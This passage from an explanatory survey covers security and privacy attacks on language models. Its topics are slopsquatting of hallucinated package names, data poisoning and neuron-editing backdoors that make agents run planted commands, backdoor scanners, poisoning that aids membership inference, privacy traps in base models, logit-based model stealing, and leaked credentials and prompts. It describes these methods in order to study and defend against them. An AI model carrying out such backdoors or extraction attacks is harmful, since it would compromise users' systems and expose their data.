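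Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, from public registries such as PyPI for the Python language and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish a package there, and neither registry reviews first uploads. When a coding model recommends a package that does not exist, an adversary can therefore create it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting:

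1. The adversary asks popular models many coding questions and collects recommended names that are missing from the registry.
2. The adversary publishes malicious packages under some of those names.
3. A programmer asks one of the models a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package, which can then run the adversary's code.

The attacker does not need to contact the programmer or tamper with the model. The attack works only if the model invents the same package name again, because nobody will install a package whose name came up only once.

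Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models name software packages that do not exist. They gave 16 models questions from the programmers' website Stack Overflow and others based on descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples and named packages 2.23 million times. In 19.7% of these mentions the package did not exist, and the models invented 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

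The team then took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39% it never recurred. An attacker can therefore find the useful names by repeating the questions.

Invented package names recur because they are often the model's most probable output. A name that follows the usual naming pattern can be more probable than the name of a real but obscure package. Excluding unlikely tokens therefore did not help and slightly raised the rate of invented names. Very random sampling was much worse, and GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of the packages it named at its highest randomness setting.

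Most of these figures come from asking a model to list the packages that a piece of code or a task requires. Without that question, only about 7% of the outputs contained an installation command. Programmers who copy the code and look up the packages themselves would therefore face a lower risk than the reported rates suggest.

### How the risk looks in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, was 4.8%, so the large gap between commercial and open models had closed for this group. The two studies collected package names differently, so small differences between their rates mean little.

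Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and found an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python.

All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Just over half of these names differed by one character from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from tutorials or extended the same naming conventions too far. Churilov estimates that a similar survey would cost about $1,160, so an adversary could search for such names cheaply.

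Few people seem to be exploiting the invented names so far. Of 2,282 names, 25 appeared in the registries within about six months, and only one had a record of malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register names to keep them from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

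Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months, so it was possible to check whether publishing the names attracts attackers. Only one of the 104 published names was registered, about the same rate as for unpublished names. However, the groups were so small that the comparison could have detected only a rise from about 1% to 10% or more.

A programmer can also introduce a false name by mistake. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports that 16 of 17 models, when asked for help with a nonexistent package, responded as if it existed. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an installation command, example code and a security tip. The model with the lowest overall rate of such errors attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft, which could make a programmer less likely to check.

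### Checking the name is not enough

Looking up every recommended package in the registry before installing it catches only names that nobody has registered, which are harmless at that point. Spracklen and colleagues point out that once an adversary has published a package under such a name, the lookup succeeds and no longer offers protection. Methods that train models to avoid names missing from the registry have the same flaw.

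Other defences reduce the number of invented package names. In the test of eight models, giving the models relevant package information cut the average rate of invented names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. Always choosing the most probable token reduced it to 19.3%, but one specialised decoding method raised it to 32.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes to eliminate invented names by monitoring the model's output during generation.

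Models can also check their own suggestions to some extent. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether a given package was valid, three were right more than 75% of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most packages valid whether or not they existed.

A company can get firmer protection by letting its computers install packages only from a list that its own staff have reviewed. An invented name would not be on the list, even if an adversary had registered it. But programmers have to wait for a review whenever they need a new package. The restriction matters most for coding agents that install packages themselves, because the code may run before any programmer has looked at the package name.

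## Poisoned data, altered weights and copied models

An adversary who can change a model's training data or its weights can add weaknesses that ordinary training would not produce. The best-known example is a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Microsoft describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned, which tells it to do what the attacker chose when the trigger appears.

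A backdoor planted through training data is a form of memorisation. If the trigger appears only in the attacker's documents, no general pattern predicts the text that follows it, so the model can learn to predict that text only by memorising its link to the trigger. Tests with ordinary questions are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because those questions do not contain the trigger.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

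Poisoning means putting chosen examples into the training data. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could realistically place. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

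The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The planted behaviour was harmless, since the model was only meant to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 means the text has visibly broken down.

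The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016%, of the largest model's training data, roughly one six-hundredth of the assumed 0.1%.

Doubling the ordinary training data of the two smaller models did not protect them either. This seems to conflict with the Hubble experiments, in which models memorised planted texts less well when trained on more data. The results may differ because the Hubble tests mostly measured whether a model retained the details of particular texts, while all 250 poisoned documents teach one simple rule about a trigger that ordinary text never uses. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

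Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They took a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

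The study leaves open whether a few hundred documents would be enough for a commercial model, which may be far larger than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic also notes that in earlier work, more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, were harder to plant than gibberish. It argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting chosen pages into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

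Bordt and Pawelczyk planted a trigger that makes a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeat its prompt. In a deployed system, such a trigger could expose the operator's instructions. But in their poisoning tests they altered about 235 million tokens, or 0.1% of the training data, so the results are not evidence that a small number of documents can plant this behaviour.

### Removing or finding a backdoor

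Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the Pythia model without poison, its language-switching backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the chat and safety training used for commercial models.

Other studies suggest that some backdoors would survive later training. Anthropic had earlier planted backdoors by fine-tuning, and a range of safety-training methods failed to remove them. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, who used poisoned pretraining data to make agents run an attacker's commands. Those backdoors survived later training on clean data.

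Developers can filter the data before training, but 250 documents are hard to find among billions of pages. They can also search the finished model for backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to AI-Radar, the scanner exploits memorisation. Given the special tokens that mark the start of a chat turn, a backdoored model often outputs parts of its poisoning data, much as models leak other memorised text. This output may include the trigger.

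AI News reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to produce a fixed sentence, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. But the clean sample was small, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. For models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most cases.

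### Editing a few neurons

An attacker who can edit the weights directly does not need to poison the training data. Each feed-forward layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, units that respond to the text so far and raise or lower the scores of some tokens. Zeng's team at Microsoft looked for dormant neurons, which can be switched off with almost no effect on the model's ordinary predictions. They rewrote a few of these to stay inactive until a trigger appears and then push the model towards a chosen command, using about one neuron per token of the command.

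A short command can do a lot of damage if the model is an agent with access to a computer, because it can download and run a longer program. In the main tests, the planted command only printed a line of text. The table shows how often the models predicted the whole command after the trigger appeared during a task:

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
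| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Neither model predicted the command in any test session that lacked the trigger. The edited Qwen model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each model attempted each task only once, so the gap could be due to chance, and a buyer who ran the usual benchmarks would probably not notice the edit.

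The attacker must be able to change the weights before someone deploys the model. An employee might have that access, and anyone who uploads a modified copy of an open model does. In 2023 Mithril Security showed how easy the second route can be when it edited GPT-J-6B to state a particular falsehood and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. The edited model still scored normally on standard benchmarks.

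The attacker also has to match the command format the victim's software expects. When Zeng and colleagues tried to cover several formats with one edit, it worked 26% to 75% of the time on two formats used in training and 40% of the time on a new one. All these rates come from recorded sessions, so they do not show how often a complete attack would succeed. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that, as of November, Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

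An AI system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea in February 2026. AI systems can also help detect the edits. Zeng's team had two newer models inspect 114 edited and 103 unedited models, one at a time and without access to the originals. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models. It wrongly flagged one unedited model and gave no verdict on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited models and wrongly called another 41% of them clean.

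An automatic detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights did better, catching 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagging 3 of 31 clean ones. That false-positive rate of nearly 10% would be a problem on a large model-sharing site. If one model in 1,000 had such an edit, fewer than 1% of the detector's flags would be correct. The team tested the detector only on the family of edits it was built to find, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try a different kind.

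Detection should be easier when the original weights are available, because fine-tuning and compression change many weights slightly, while this kind of edit changes a few weights a lot. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend that model-sharing sites compare each modified model with its declared original. They also recommend digital signatures, which show who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the signer is honest.

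If these checks miss a backdoor, operators can limit the damage by restricting and logging what an agent does, as David C advises for prompt injection. Zeng and colleagues also recommend requiring a person to approve important commands before an agent runs them.

### Poisoning that exposes other people's data

Poisoning can also make a model leak records that the attacker did not supply. Unusual records are the easiest to detect in a membership test, so the attack in *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) makes an ordinary record unusual.

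Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a developer trained an image classifier on a certain photograph of a ship. The attacker adds several copies of the photograph to the training data, all with the same wrong label, such as "frog". The model learns from these copies that the picture shows a frog. If the developer's data also contains the correctly labelled original, it contradicts the copies and makes a large difference to the model's output for that photograph. Adding correctly labelled copies would not help, because the model would then recognise the photograph whether or not the developer had used it.

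For one photograph of a ship, the model's confidence in the right label was originally between 99.98% and 100%, whether or not the photograph was in the training data. After 16 mislabelled copies were added to the training data, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the original was also there and between 0% and 2.4% if it was not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the original was in the training data.

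The same approach works for other attacks:

| What the attacker wants to learn | Poisoned examples per target | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Membership of a random photograph | 8 | 7% found | 59% found |
| Membership of the photographs hardest to detect | 4 | 0.1% found | 43% found |
| A person's gender in demographic data | 16 | 1% found | 30% found |
| A secret six-digit number in text | 64 | 9,018 guesses | 230 guesses |

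The first three rows give true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the last gives the median number of guesses. The second row matters most for ordinary people. Someone whose record resembles thousands of others is normally at little risk from membership inference, but a few poisoned examples can remove that protection. Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs. With 16 mislabelled copies, a single confidence threshold worked nearly as well as training 128 shadow models.

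Without poisoning, the gender attack did worse than guessing from known correlations, so the model gave the attacker nothing useful. Poisoning made the model leak information about gender beyond what those correlations revealed.

For the six-digit number, Tramèr and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The attacker repeatedly inserted the words that precede the secret, followed by a string of zeros, which made the model confident in a wrong answer. To reach 230 guesses, the attacker also had to choose those preceding words, for example by sending the victim a message just before the victim typed the secret. An attacker who could not choose them benefited much less, and only if they knew at least eight tokens of the text before the secret.

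In these attacks, the attacker must choose a target before training starts, and someone who poisons a web page can't be sure that a developer will collect it in time. The risk is more immediate when a few organisations train a model together. In another experiment, one party supplied half of the training data and gave all its examples the same label. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this raised the share of the other party's records that the attack identified from 9% to 16%. Cryptography that lets two hospitals train a model together without revealing their records to each other would not prevent this, because the attacker follows the protocol and only chooses bad data.

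Differential privacy protects against poisoning because it limits the influence of any record in any dataset, including a poisoned one. Tramèr and colleagues tried a less demanding measure, capping the loss a single example can contribute during training. A moderate cap greatly weakened the attack on chosen photographs but did not stop ordinary membership inference or the attack by a party that controls half the data. A very strict cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance but lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

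### Base models that capture fine-tuning data

If a hospital downloads a model and fine-tunes it on patient records, those records may not stay in the hospital. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows that the model's supplier can build traps into it that store some of the records in its weights.

A trap is a neuron that responds to very few inputs. When a record x activates it, one step of training changes the neuron's weights w and its bias b as follows:

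change in w = −η × g × x and change in b = −η × g

Here η is the size of the training step and g is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. Dividing the first change by the second gives x, as in the attack on federated learning. The supplier knows the starting values, so it needs only the finished weights to recover x.

In federated learning the adversary sees each update, but here the record has to stay intact through thousands of later training steps. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed traps that work only once, by amplifying the neuron's output so strongly that the model gets the captured record wrong. The large correction that follows switches the neuron off, so later records do not activate it or overwrite the captured one.

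The method recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from BERT, a language model, and from an image model. They included almost perfect copies of questions, such as one about how the date of Easter is determined. The recovered images were recognisable but grey, because the traps stored smaller versions without colour.

The attack has several limits:

- The victim has to fine-tune all the weights for a classification task. Feng and Tramèr did not test LoRA.
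- If the model happens to classify a captured record correctly, the trap may stay open and can ruin the model. To reduce this risk, they used fewer traps than there were classes, and they report only the runs in which the model remained useful.
- The traps take up space in the model and lower its accuracy, although an attacker could compensate by offering a larger model.
- Recovering whole records from BERT or the image model requires the finished weights. With queries alone, it worked only on a much simpler network, where it took fewer than 10,000 queries.

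Testing for membership is easier. A supplier who already has a particular record can build a neuron that responds only to that record, then query the fine-tuned model to learn with certainty whether the hospital used the record. A second paper titled *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes a simpler attack that makes membership inference more precise on most common types of base model.

That paper recommends that developers publish checksums, short codes calculated from a model file that change if anyone alters the file. A hospital can then confirm that it has the developer's version. A checksum gives no protection if the developer is the attacker.

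Differential privacy during fine-tuning limits how much a trap in the base model can reveal, but many developers choose weak settings because known attacks on ordinary models extract much less than the mathematical limit allows. Feng and Tramèr found that their membership attack came close to that limit, even though it used only queries to the finished model. A weak setting that looks safe in tests on an unaltered base model may therefore fail on a tampered one.

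### When robustness costs privacy

Some defences against one attack make another easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether adversarial training makes membership inference more successful. On equal numbers of members and non-members, adversarial training raised the attack's accuracy from 57% to 76% against a CIFAR-10 classifier, from 56% to 69% against a model that recognises faces, and from 57% to 64% against one that recognises clothing. All six defences they tested against adversarial examples made membership inference more successful.

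Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to small alterations of each training image. This gives each image more influence on the model, and the resistance carries over poorly to new images. The CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 96% of attacked training images but only 47% of attacked new ones. An adversary can use this gap to infer whether an image was in the training data, by altering it slightly and checking whether the model's confidence stays high.

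Song and colleagues measured only average accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, repeated the comparison using LiRA. They also found that adversarial training increases leakage, but among adversarially trained models, the more resistant ones did not necessarily leak more. A developer who has already accepted the leakage from adversarial training may therefore be able to improve resistance without increasing it further.

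It may also be possible to reduce this privacy risk. *DeMem* (2024) proposes a form of adversarial training designed to limit memorisation. For ordinary classifiers, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* finds that standard measures against overfitting, or starting from a pretrained model, remove much of LiRA's advantage without reducing accuracy. These measures may help less in adversarial training, where overfitting is harder to avoid, as the gap between 96% and 47% shows. For now, a hospital that wants its scan classifier to resist altered images should repeat its membership tests after adversarial training.

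### Copying a model through queries

An adversary with only black-box access can sometimes recover part of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this with commercial models from OpenAI. Their attack targets the last layer, which turns the model's internal summary of the text into a score for every token:

scores = W × h

Here h is the summary, a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers, and W is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has many more tokens than h has numbers, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

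In a tiny model with five tokens and a summary, h, of two numbers, every list of five scores is a mixture of the same two lists, which are the columns of the weight matrix W. An adversary who has seen two lists that aren't multiples of each other can build any later one by adding multiples of them. With a real model, the adversary collects lists until every new one can be built from those already collected. The number of independent lists gives the length of h, and the lists give W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

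The team spent less than $20 to recover this layer from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that the models' summaries had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. They also found the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI's service did not return every score, but the team could work out the rest because it let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the team warned them. A provider can block this attack by withholding probabilities or by not letting customers combine them with score adjustments.

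The method recovers only one layer, which is a small part of a model. It does not extend to the earlier layers because their calculations are not simple multiplications. According to Feng and Tramèr, methods that recover every weight exactly work only on small networks and usually need very high-precision outputs.

An adversary can instead build a substitute by sending the target many inputs and training their own model to reproduce its answers. The weights will differ, but the adversary has white-box access to the substitute and can use it to prepare adversarial examples without the provider noticing. Some of these will also work on the target, just as attacks built on open CLIP models worked on commercial chatbots. A substitute is much less useful for recovering private records, because it is trained on the target's answers rather than on the target's training data.

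Providers can make copying a model slower and more expensive by limiting the number of queries and watching for accounts that send unusually many. They cannot prevent it completely, because every useful answer to a customer can also be used to train a substitute model.

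## How large the exposure is in deployed systems

Researchers carried out nearly all the known attacks on memorised data, and they often planted the data themselves or already had a copy of the text. There is much less evidence of harm outside the laboratory. Some of the largest figures cited have little to do with memorisation, because they count secrets in datasets or prompts rather than in a model's weights.

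### Working credentials in public datasets

*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, June 2026) describes a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face by Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked passwords and access keys. In 187 million files, the company found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets. According to SC Media, it reported in February 2025 that it had found about 12,000 such credentials in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers train models on.

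Some of the credentials could be used to do serious damage. Each of 223 tokens for GitHub, where programmers store and share code, would let a stranger change the owner's software. Another credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information, which Ayrey estimates covers 3.7% of the world's population. Many others gave access to very little. The median database of one common type held only 2.8 megabytes, and the databases' names suggest that many belonged to tutorials and hobby projects.

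A key in a dataset becomes a security risk in a deployed model only if a developer trains on the dataset without filtering out the key, the model memorises it, an adversary extracts it, and the key still works. The scan searched files, so its total does not estimate how many keys any model could output.

Models do have room for them. The secret part of an Amazon cloud key is 40 random characters, or about 240 bits. If every credential in the scan were that size, then:

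221,303 × 240 bits ≈ 53 million bits ≈ 6.6 megabytes

That is less than 0.2% of the 3.6 gigabytes that an 8-billion-parameter model might hold. A model is unlikely to memorise a key that appears only once in its training data, but SC Media reports that 63% of the secrets in Common Crawl appeared on more than one page.

One key in the Hugging Face scan belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code containing it into a chatbot, the conversation ended up in a public research dataset called LMSYS-Chat-1M, and people copied that dataset about 18 times. In the Hubble experiments, 16 copies were enough for a model to memorise invented biographies. That result may not apply to this key, because a developer is unlikely to train on every copy of the same dataset, and a commercial corpus is far larger than Hubble's.

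The more immediate danger is that anyone can download the dataset and read the key without using a model. The owner can deal with both risks by revoking the key, which makes the copies in the files and in the weights useless, but personal details such as a diagnosis or a home address can't be revoked.

### How often models reproduce training text

Developers who publish memorisation rates mostly use some version of the standard completion test on random training passages. In Google's 2022 report on PaLM, the largest, 540-billion-parameter model completed 2.4% of the passages exactly. The rate was 0.75% for passages that appeared once in the training data and over 40% for those that appeared more than 500 times. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gives a rate of about 1% for the 405-billion-parameter model. In Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3, the rates were lower than for earlier Google models,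 and an automated tool found no personal information in the memorised output.

The 0.75% figure is one of the few published memorisation rates for text that appeared only once in the training data. It is probably too high as an estimate of memorisation from a single exposure, because it does not account for predictable text or near-duplicates.

Ordinary users rarely type the first 50 tokens of a training document, so they see far less copying than these tests produce. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the best figures, which come from the *New York Times* lawsuit and related cases. OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Its expert searched them and reported 24 cases of verbatim reproduction, or 0.00012%. The news organisations' experts put the rate between 0.000002% for *The Intercept* and 0.00011% for the *Times*. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

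The rate for *The Intercept* would be less than one conversation in 20 million, so at least some of the experts must have divided by something other than the number of conversations. Still, nobody in the case seems to dispute that this kind of copying is rare in normal use. But at OpenAI's rate, a chatbot handling 100 million conversations a day would reproduce training text in about 120 of them.

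Deliberate attempts did better, though not by as much as the book extractions might suggest. The news organisations' experts sent more than 250 million prompts to versions of the models that included some the public cannot use. They got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those works. If the works were all the same length, that would be at most about 0.1% of the total text:

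2.6% × 4.4% ≈ 0.11%

All these numbers come from an ongoing dispute, and each side has an interest in how the court counts. In September 2026 both sides asked the judge, Sidney Stein, to rule without a trial. The numbers also concern news articles, which many websites quote and which OpenAI has had strong reason to stop its models from repeating since the *Times* sued. There seems to be no comparable count for phone numbers, medical details or other private data.

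Verbatim output can come from retrieved documents rather than the model's weights. CNN sued the search company Perplexity in May 2026 over more than 17,000 works, and its complaint describes an assistant that reproduced a paywalled article. Rijo points out that such a system may have retrieved the article.

### Two million prompts with fake secrets

The largest test of leaks from real AI services examined prompts. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, published by the security firm Dragos on 19 November, Moore (2026) put fake secrets into two million prompts to see who would use them. Some were working Amazon keys that opened only empty, closely monitored accounts, and others were web links that existed nowhere else. If someone tried a key or opened a link, they or their software must have read that particular prompt. Moore's decoys resemble the canaries used in memorisation research, but they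 show where a prompt has travelled rather than what a model has learned.

Many customers send prompts through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several companies that run the model. Those companies sometimes forward the request again. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that Moore's team traced about 2,000 routes between July and November, and that several hundred of them passed through a system the team could not identify.

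Attackers had broken into three of the companies running models, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attacker copied every request the team sent during a few short periods in late October. These included requests that the company had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. At the other two companies, some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" flag, which is supposed to mean that nobody stores the prompt. In some cases, the attackers started testing the Amazon keys and looking for files and more passwords within hours.

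Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one open marketplace, the sellers offering models at the lowest price logged whatever customers sent. Someone on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them into a login by hand. An unnamed Chinese AI lab fetched the secret links in more than half the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those sent with a request not to collect or retain data. One of these links appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after the team sent it, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

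A fetched link proves that some system processed the prompt, but not that anyone trained a model on it. The results also do not show how likely a leak is for an average customer, because the team deliberately sent prompts through many routes, including some cheap resellers.

On 22 November the router OpenRouter said that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 of its connections to models. Neither it nor Dragos has named the companies involved. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists three firms that have confirmed incidents of their own:

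- Together AI lost stored samples of customers' prompts after an AI coding agent published an access token by mistake. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) confirms that prompts from June and July leaked, and Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that five planted credentials were among them.
- At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was running without its full protections and could read requests as the server processed them.
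- Novita sent some requests to another company's service because of a routing error.

All of these prompts would have leaked even if the models had memorised nothing. For a company whose staff paste passwords into a chatbot, prompt theft is a much better documented danger than extraction from the model's weights. The two can be connected, as with the Brazilian key.

### Has anyone exploited memorised data?

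There seems to be no publicly documented case in which a criminal extracted memorised private data from a deployed model and used it for fraud, blackmail or a break-in. The closest examples are demonstrations. Nasr and colleagues recovered personal contact details from ChatGPT. In 2023, Yizhan Huang and colleagues tested whether code-completion tools, including GitHub Copilot, would output credentials from public code, and two of the credentials they obtained were valid.

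The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. If a thief uses a key that was once on a public web page, the owner cannot tell whether the thief got it from the page, a dataset or a model. Moore could identify the source of each theft because each secret had been in only one place. A developer could do something similar by hiding working decoy keys in training data that it never publishes, then watching for their use. This would detect real extraction, provided the model memorised the decoys and nobody stole the data itself.

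Another, simpler explanation is that criminals have easier options. Extracting a particular secret from a model takes many queries and may well fail, whereas Truffle Security's scan found hundreds of thousands of working credentials in files that anyone can download. For now, attackers have little reason to try extracting secrets from a model first, though that could change as owners revoke exposed keys and sites remove them.

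### When a model counts as a copy

The clearest consequences of memorisation so far have been legal. If a model's weights contain a copy of a book, a company that makes the model or downloads it to a server has copied the book, even if no user ever sees the text. If the weights hold only information from which the model might assemble the text, the output may still infringe copyright, but the model itself probably doesn't. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) sets out this difference, and courts in Germany and Britain have reached opposite conclusions about whether weights contain copies.

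On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in reply to simple prompts, and the court held that the model contained copies of them. OpenAI appealed, and no decision on the appeal seems to have been reported.

The same court went further in a case against the music generator Suno at the end of July 2026. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung* reports that Suno lost on most points. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to a JPEG or an MP3, which also discards some of the original but still counts as a copy. This too is a first-instance ruling.

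The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion a week before the OpenAI judgment. Getty Images argued that Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had trained abroad on Getty's photographs, became an "infringing copy" once it came into the UK. The court disagreed, finding that the model's weights do not store the photographs. In December 2025 it gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. In September 2026, The Freelance still treated the High Court's ruling as the British position.

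The rulings may conflict less than they appear to. GEMA could show the court lyrics that the model had produced. Getty's argument did not depend on extracting particular photographs, so the High Court did not have to decide how the law applies when someone can extract them. Still, the High Court's finding that Stable Diffusion stores no images is hard to reconcile with the 94 training images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from it, if the finding is read as a general description of the model.

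American courts have not yet decided the question, although more than 100 copyright suits over generative AI are pending. The courts have generally rejected the broader claim that a model infringes copyright in everything it trained on. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's weights to be a fixed copy, but Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cites no case in support.

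They expect courts to be practical and find that a model contains a copy only when the work is straightforward to extract, though they call this likely result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases but had no such clients in July 2026. Under such a test, a court could reasonably find that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel but not of *The Da Vinci Code*. Extracting the first book seems straightforward enough, but most of what the model had memorised of the second was out of practical reach.

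Cooper and Grimmelmann count a model as a copy of a work only if its probability of producing the work is high enough to rule out coincidence. They also consider a stricter rule, under which any chance of producing the work would be enough. That rule would make a language model a copy of every existing book and many unwritten ones, because a model normally gives every sequence of tokens some tiny probability.

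*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) objects that existing reconstruction attacks do not necessarily show whether a copy exists in the model. It also cites the legal scholar Oren Bracha, who holds that the physical side of copying is outside what copyright protects. The *Harry Potter* extraction makes the technical objection look weak for long passages, but better measurements will not settle whether the law should call what the weights hold a copy.

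### Personal data in the weights

A model can contain someone's personal data without containing a copy of anything they wrote. European data protection law applies if the weights contain information about identifiable people, but some regulators have doubted that they do. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data, because the weights contain only fragments and the relationships between them.

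The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different view that December, concluding in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. An authority can treat such a model as anonymous only if it is satisfied that anyone is very unlikely to be able to extract data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that users are very unlikely to obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The authority has to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The attacks that the Board says a developer should test include membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction.

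The Board requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" but does not put a number on it. A reproduction rate like the one in the ChatGPT logs might satisfy an authority that accidental disclosure is unlikely enough, if the rate held for personal data too, but it would be little evidence of what a determined adversary could extract. A model like the one that filled in 40% of the hidden email addresses in Wang and Asokan's experiment would presumably fail the test. Developers who publish their weights may find the test harder to meet because they cannot limit queries or filter the output.

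The opinion guides the national authorities but does not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means. The opinion matters to developers mainly because of the remedies. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer or order it to delete the data. In serious cases, the authority can order it to delete the model, which is why methods for removing particular records from a trained model have attracted legal as well as technical interest.

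## Defences applied to the data and during training

Keeping a person's data out of the training set, or limiting how much the model can learn from any one record, wastes less than deleting the whole model later to remove that data.

To remove personal data, developers usually run software that tags names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details, then delete or replace whatever it tags. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, point out several weaknesses. The software makes mistakes, and whether a detail is private depends on its context. A surgeon's name, for example, is public on a hospital's website but private in a list of patients. Confidential text that names nobody, such as a company's plans, often contains nothing for the software to tag. The paper also cites studies in which models trained on cleaned data still leaked.

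### Removing duplicates

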